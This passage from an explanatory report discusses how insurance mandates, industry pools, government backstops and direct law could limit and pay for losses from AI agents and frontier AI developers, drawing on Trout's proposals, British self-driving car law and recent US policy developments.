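Large companies often combine policies from several insurers in an arrangement called a tower. Romanosky and colleagues cite towers of $200 million to $300 million for cyber risks in some industries. Splitting the cover this way gives each insurer less incentive to inspect. Suppose ten insurers share losses equally, and a $500,000 inspection would reduce their total expected claims by $1 million. The inspection is worthwhile for the group, but each insurer saves only $100,000, so none would pay for it alone.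 They could share the cost or rely on one insurer to lead.

A retailer's insurer would probably have the most influence over a few especially dangerous agents, such as one that controls warehouse machinery or can change the prices in every shop. The retailer loses little by accepting limits on those agents if it can still run the rest as it chooses.

#### Frontier developers

Companies that build the most powerful models meet several of Trout's favourable conditions: there are only a few such companies, they could cause rare disasters, and competition gives them a reason to neglect safety. Trout thinks insurers could do the most good here, but he doesn't expect them to without government intervention.

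The small policies now on sale give insurers little power over these developers. A developer might accept an outside test of its safeguards to get $50 million of cover. But if the insurer demanded that it delay a model worth billions of dollars, the developer would probably give up the policy.

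## Could law make insurance and limits compulsory?

A law could stop a developer from giving up its policy. A developer that needed insurance to release a model would have to accept some insurer's terms. If every insurer refused to cover it, it could not release the model. Owners of nuclear reactors and oil tankers already face this kind of rule.

Compulsory insurance would also give insurers more reason to work on safety. Trout points out that in a voluntary market, customers may drop their policies if their insurer makes them much safer. Customers that must stay insured can still switch to a rival, but they can't go without insurance.

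A law could require cover that nobody will sell. After talking to insurers, Trout estimates that a few might offer a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for 6% to 10% of the limit per year. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. A law that required $2 billion of cover without helping to create it would effectively ban frontier AI.

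Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring less cover, but a small amount may change little. If the startup with $20 million in assets had to carry $10 million of cover, victims of a $1 billion loss could still collect at most $30 million, and the insurer would have little reason to insist on expensive safeguards.

### What does the law require now?

No country appears to require insurance for AI agents in general, or for the developers of the most powerful models. The closest rules concern vehicles. California, for example, requires companies testing driverless cars on its roads to show that they could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance or other means.

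In 2020 the European Parliament asked for a broader law that would have required operators of high-risk AI systems to buy liability insurance, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other damage. The European Commission left compulsory insurance out of its proposed AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew.

The American government prefers to rely on existing liability law. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing law would work better than new rules. But Eastland adds that few precedents settle whether the developer or the user of a rogue agent has to pay. This is a problem for any insurance mandate, because a company's liability policy would pay a victim nothing if a court found the company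 not liable.

Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports. The competing proposals are unlikely to advance soon, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*. Some states have acted on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects whistleblowers and requires major developers to tell the government what safeguards they have, Trout writes. An insurer could use such disclosures to check a developer's answers on an insurance application.

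#### The White House accord and directors' cover

In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside audits. The accord does not require insurance, but Sacks suggested that insurance could help enforce it. According to Hindustan Times, he said an insurer could in some circumstances deny cover to directors and officers because of a safety problem reported internally under the accord.

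An insurer might argue, for example, that the directors knew about the problem and hid it when they renewed the policy. Directors who could lose their own money would then have a strong reason to deal with a warning, but also a reason to discourage employees from putting warnings in writing. Sacks's idea applies to fewer cases than it may seem, because directors buy this insurance partly to cover poor decisions, and a written warning does not by itself prove dishonesty.

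### Who would set the limits, and who would pay?

A law could require every firm that uses AI agents to insure them. Trout favours a much narrower mandate, covering only a few frontier developers and only catastrophes. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes compulsory pools for particular industries, based on shipowners' mutual clubs. A government can also provide a backstop by paying part of the losses that private insurers cannot bear.

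| Design | Who sets limits on the AI system | Who bears the largest losses |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate for all deployers | Each insurer, as far as competition allows | Victims, once the policy and the firm's assets run out |
| Trout's narrow mandate | One specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers | The developer above about $2 billion, then victims |
| Afroze's industry pools | Boards that the member firms elect | Reinsurers above $500 million, as far as their cover goes |
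| Government backstop | Private insurers, unless the government adds its own conditions | Mostly taxpayers, up to any cap |

#### A mandate for all deployers

Car insurance is the usual model for a broad mandate. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that car insurers fund honest crash tests because they pay for the crashes, and that compulsory insurance for AI developers would create a similar interest in accurate testing. If deployers had to carry insurance, their insurers might likewise fund tests of the most popular agent platforms.

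Car insurance also shows how little a mandate can require. Many American states set the minimum coverage for one person's injuries at only $25,000. Insurers that have to cover millions of drivers mostly adjust the price instead of telling each driver where to drive.

Trout expects a broad mandate for AI insurance, with coverage limits of around $100 million, to do little for safety. He predicts that insurers would compete for customers, learn from claims as they arrived, and exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest companies would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own. His prediction is more convincing for catastrophes than for the furniture maker's payment agent, because an insurer can learn from many small losses and a bank can enforce a payment cap cheaply.

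Enforcement would be difficult, however, because nobody outside a firm can see that it has put an AI agent to work in its accounts department. By contrast, a police officer can check a car's number plate, and a port official can ask to see a tanker's certificate. The law could require banks to ask for proof of insurance before giving an agent its own login. But a firm could get around this by letting the agent use an employee's login, which would also remove the agent's separate cap.

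#### A narrow mandate for frontier developers

Trout's proposal would require a few frontier developers to each carry about $2 billion or more of insurance for specified catastrophes. The policy could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure, biological and chemical weapons, or failures that spread through large numbers of AI agents. A developer could not use a captive, which is an insurer it owns, and the insurer would need a high financial strength rating.

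Since nobody sells such a policy, Trout wants the government to give developers the choice of forming a non-profit mutual. If they didn't, the government would make private insurers cover them through a joint underwriting association, a pool for risks that the ordinary market refuses. The association would charge higher premiums, which would give developers a reason to form the mutual. In his later article, Trout proposes starting with a voluntary mutual and imposing the mandate only if that fails.

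*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, describes a mutual insurer that would enforce standards, review its members' incidents and pay for shared safety research. Such an insurer could set limits specific to frontier AI, such as refusing to cover tests of hacking ability unless outside engineers had confirmed that the models could not reach the internet. All three authors have worked for AIUC, which sells AI insurance.

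The larger policy would give the insurer a much stronger interest in safety. With a $2 billion limit, a safeguard that halved a 1% yearly chance of disaster would save the insurer $10 million a year on average, forty times as much as with a $50 million limit. But the insurer would still save nothing if a safeguard reduced a $100 billion disaster to a $10 billion one, because both losses exceed the limit.

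Law could also encourage a mutual by making developers liable for one another. Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) describes a proposal in which the other frontier firms share the liability that one of them cannot pay. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets caused a $25 billion loss, and four others split the remainder equally. Each of the four would owe $5 billion for a rival's mistake, so each would want to know what its rivals were doing. The firms might then insure one another, as many large American law firms do. However, a careful developer could go bankrupt because of a careless one.

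#### Industry pools

Afroze would begin with separate pools for financial services, healthcare and employment. AI vendors and the firms using their systems would have to join once they passed a threshold, such as 10,000 AI employment decisions a year. Members with better safeguards would pay less, and a pool could suspend a member's cover until the member fixed its failings. The furniture maker would fall outside all three pools.

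A victim would claim directly from the pool without having to prove that anyone was at fault. The pool would then recover the money from any member that had caused the harm through negligence or by breaking the rules. Each pool might pay the first $50 million of a claim, share the next $450 million with the other pools, and buy reinsurance for anything above that. On an $800 million claim, one pool would pay $50 million, all the pools together $450 million, and reinsurers $300 million.

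The shipping clubs are evidence that competitors can share very large claims. For 2025–26, their joint reinsurance covered claims of up to $3.1 billion, and a further arrangement among members raised the total to about $9 billion. But AI claims are more likely than shipping claims to arise at the same time from the same cause, because a hospital, a bank and a recruitment firm may all use the same model. If that model failed and all three pools had claims at once, sharing losses between them would help much less.

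Elected vendors and deployers would make up the boards that set the safety rules. These firms understand the technology and would pay for one another's failures, but they would also bear the cost of strict rules. The job applicants and patients whom the rules protect would have no seat on the boards.

#### A government backstop

Congress created the best-known model, the American terrorism insurance programme, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers must offer terrorism cover. After a large attack, each insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $700 million of losses would bear $300 million, and the government $400 million.

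AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* values the programme partly because insurers still have their own money at stake. It also describes the Treasury's annual "data call", which asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined attack. In a similar exercise for AI, insurers could estimate what they would owe if a widely used model sent payments to the wrong recipients for a day. Their answers might reveal how much silent coverage they had sold.

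A backstop does not limit what AI agents may do. The government could add limits by sharing losses only under policies with certain conditions, such as a payment cap that a bank enforces. Without such conditions, the backstop would mainly make dangerous agents cheaper to insure.

Governments could also combine these designs. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool for recurring losses, and federal reinsurance for extreme ones. Trout and colleagues would add catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest but lose some or all of their value if a specified disaster happens. These bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry, but investors would first need a clear definition of an AI disaster.

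### How Britain insures self-driving cars

British law on self-driving cars comes closest to a working example, because it deals with both who pays and what the machine may do. Part 1 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove that the driver was careless or that the software was defective. After paying, the insurer can claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

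The insurer can limit this duty only in narrow circumstances. Section 4 of the Act covers accidents that result directly from software changes the policy prohibits, or from a failure to install updates that the insured person knew, or should have known, were safety-critical. Suppose an owner ignores such an update, and the car injures both the owner and a cyclist as a result.

| Injured person | What the insurer owes |
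|---|---|
| The cyclist | Full compensation, which the insurer can then recover from the owner as far as the policy allows |
| The owner | Possibly nothing, if the policy excludes accidents caused by missed updates |

The furniture maker's policy could adopt a similar rule for harm to others, but the law imposes this one on every insurer. A similar law for AI agents could treat a manager who switched off a payment cap like an owner who made prohibited changes to a car's software. The 2018 Act covers injury and property damage, but the harm from a payment agent is mostly financial, so lawmakers would have to decide whether to include purely financial losses.

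The legal scholar James Goudkamp notes that this part of the Act has been in force in Great Britain since April 2021. But it covers vehicles on a list that the government must keep, according to *Automated vehicles* (2022), and that list was still empty in 2025. The insurer's duty is therefore an example of how to write such a law, and there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds limits on authority. The government authorises a vehicle's self-driving features for particular locations and circumstances, such as motorways in good weather, and can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. In 2025 the government said it planned pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and the full authorisation scheme in the second half of 2027.

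The state decides where a car may drive itself, and the insurer compensates the people the car injures. This division would be harder to apply to AI agents, because thousands of identical cars can share one authorisation, but two firms that rent the same agent may give it completely different powers.

### Objections to compulsory insurance

One objection is that insurers would become regulators whom nobody elected. If a government agency bans a product, the company can usually demand reasons and challenge them in court, whereas an insurer can often simply refuse coverage. This matters more under Trout's mandate, because a developer rejected by the only insurer could not turn to another. Trout notes that American law already bars a mutual from arbitrarily excluding an AI company. The mandate could also require published standards and a right of appeal, but each protection would make the insurer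 slower and more like a government agency.

A single insurer might also set standards too low. Trout explains that when courts judge negligence by comparing a firm with the rest of its industry, an insurer that covers the whole industry can reduce claims by keeping the usual level of care low. He therefore prefers strict liability, which does not depend on how much care firms usually take.

Insurers might also lobby for weaker liability. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby against it, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found little evidence that the insurance lobby influenced them. But British boiler insurers helped to defeat compulsory inspection, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on Trout's reply.

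Compulsory insurance could also shut out small firms. If the cheapest policy cost $3,000 a year, a shop whose agent saved it $2,500 a year in staff time would have to stop using the agent, while a large retailer could easily afford the policy. Trout suggests that the required cover could grow with a developer's activity. For deployers, the law could exempt any agent whose enforced limits kept its largest possible loss below, say, $50,000. This would give the shop a reason to adopt limits, since it could then use its agent without buying a policy.

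The objection to a backstop is that it subsidises risk. The American terrorism programme charges insurers no premium in advance, although the Treasury can recover some of its costs later through a surcharge on policyholders. Free protection against AI disasters could encourage developers to take more risks, whereas terrorism insurance does not cause terrorism. Trout argues that a well-designed backstop would charge for the risk, much like a tax on pollution, and that a poorly designed one would create severe moral hazard. To charge for the risk, the government would have to price the disasters that private insurers find hardest to price.

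Trout also takes seriously the worry that insurance will displace direct regulation and leave governments without their own expertise. He replies that insurance and regulation can support each other, as when car insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags. Nuclear power supports his view, but the nuclear regulator could shut down a reactor whatever the insurers thought. The combination would be much weaker if lawmakers treated an insurance mandate as a reason not to create a regulator.

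### Could the law set the limits directly?

A direct rule would apply even to firms without insurance, and it would not depend on how much of a loss an insurer had to pay. Anthropic's draft federal bill, for example, would require the largest developers to test their models, report major incidents and undergo regular reviews by outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). An insurer that found an imminent danger of a kind the bill lists might only raise its price, but an evaluator that found one would have 72 hours to tell the Department of Commerce, which could ask a federal judge to halt the model.

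The government could halt a model only if it showed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts says no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed has caused that much harm. CNA reports that developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. A lenient evaluator might therefore still win more business. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives.

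The wholesaler's and furniture maker's agents would both fall far below the bill's thresholds. If a law aimed at such agents set a single payment cap, it would not suit every firm. A $5,000 cap is sensible for the wholesaler, but a shipping company that buys $500,000 of fuel at a time would need an employee to approve each fuel purchase. A legislature would also struggle to update the cap as agents improved.

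The law could instead require every payment agent to have its own login and a cap that the bank enforces, but let the firm and its insurer choose the amount. A firm without insurance would still need a cap, although it could set one so high that it made no difference. The law could deal with that by requiring insurance only when the cap exceeds a certain amount, so that a firm that gave its agent more authority would have to find an insurer willing to cover it.
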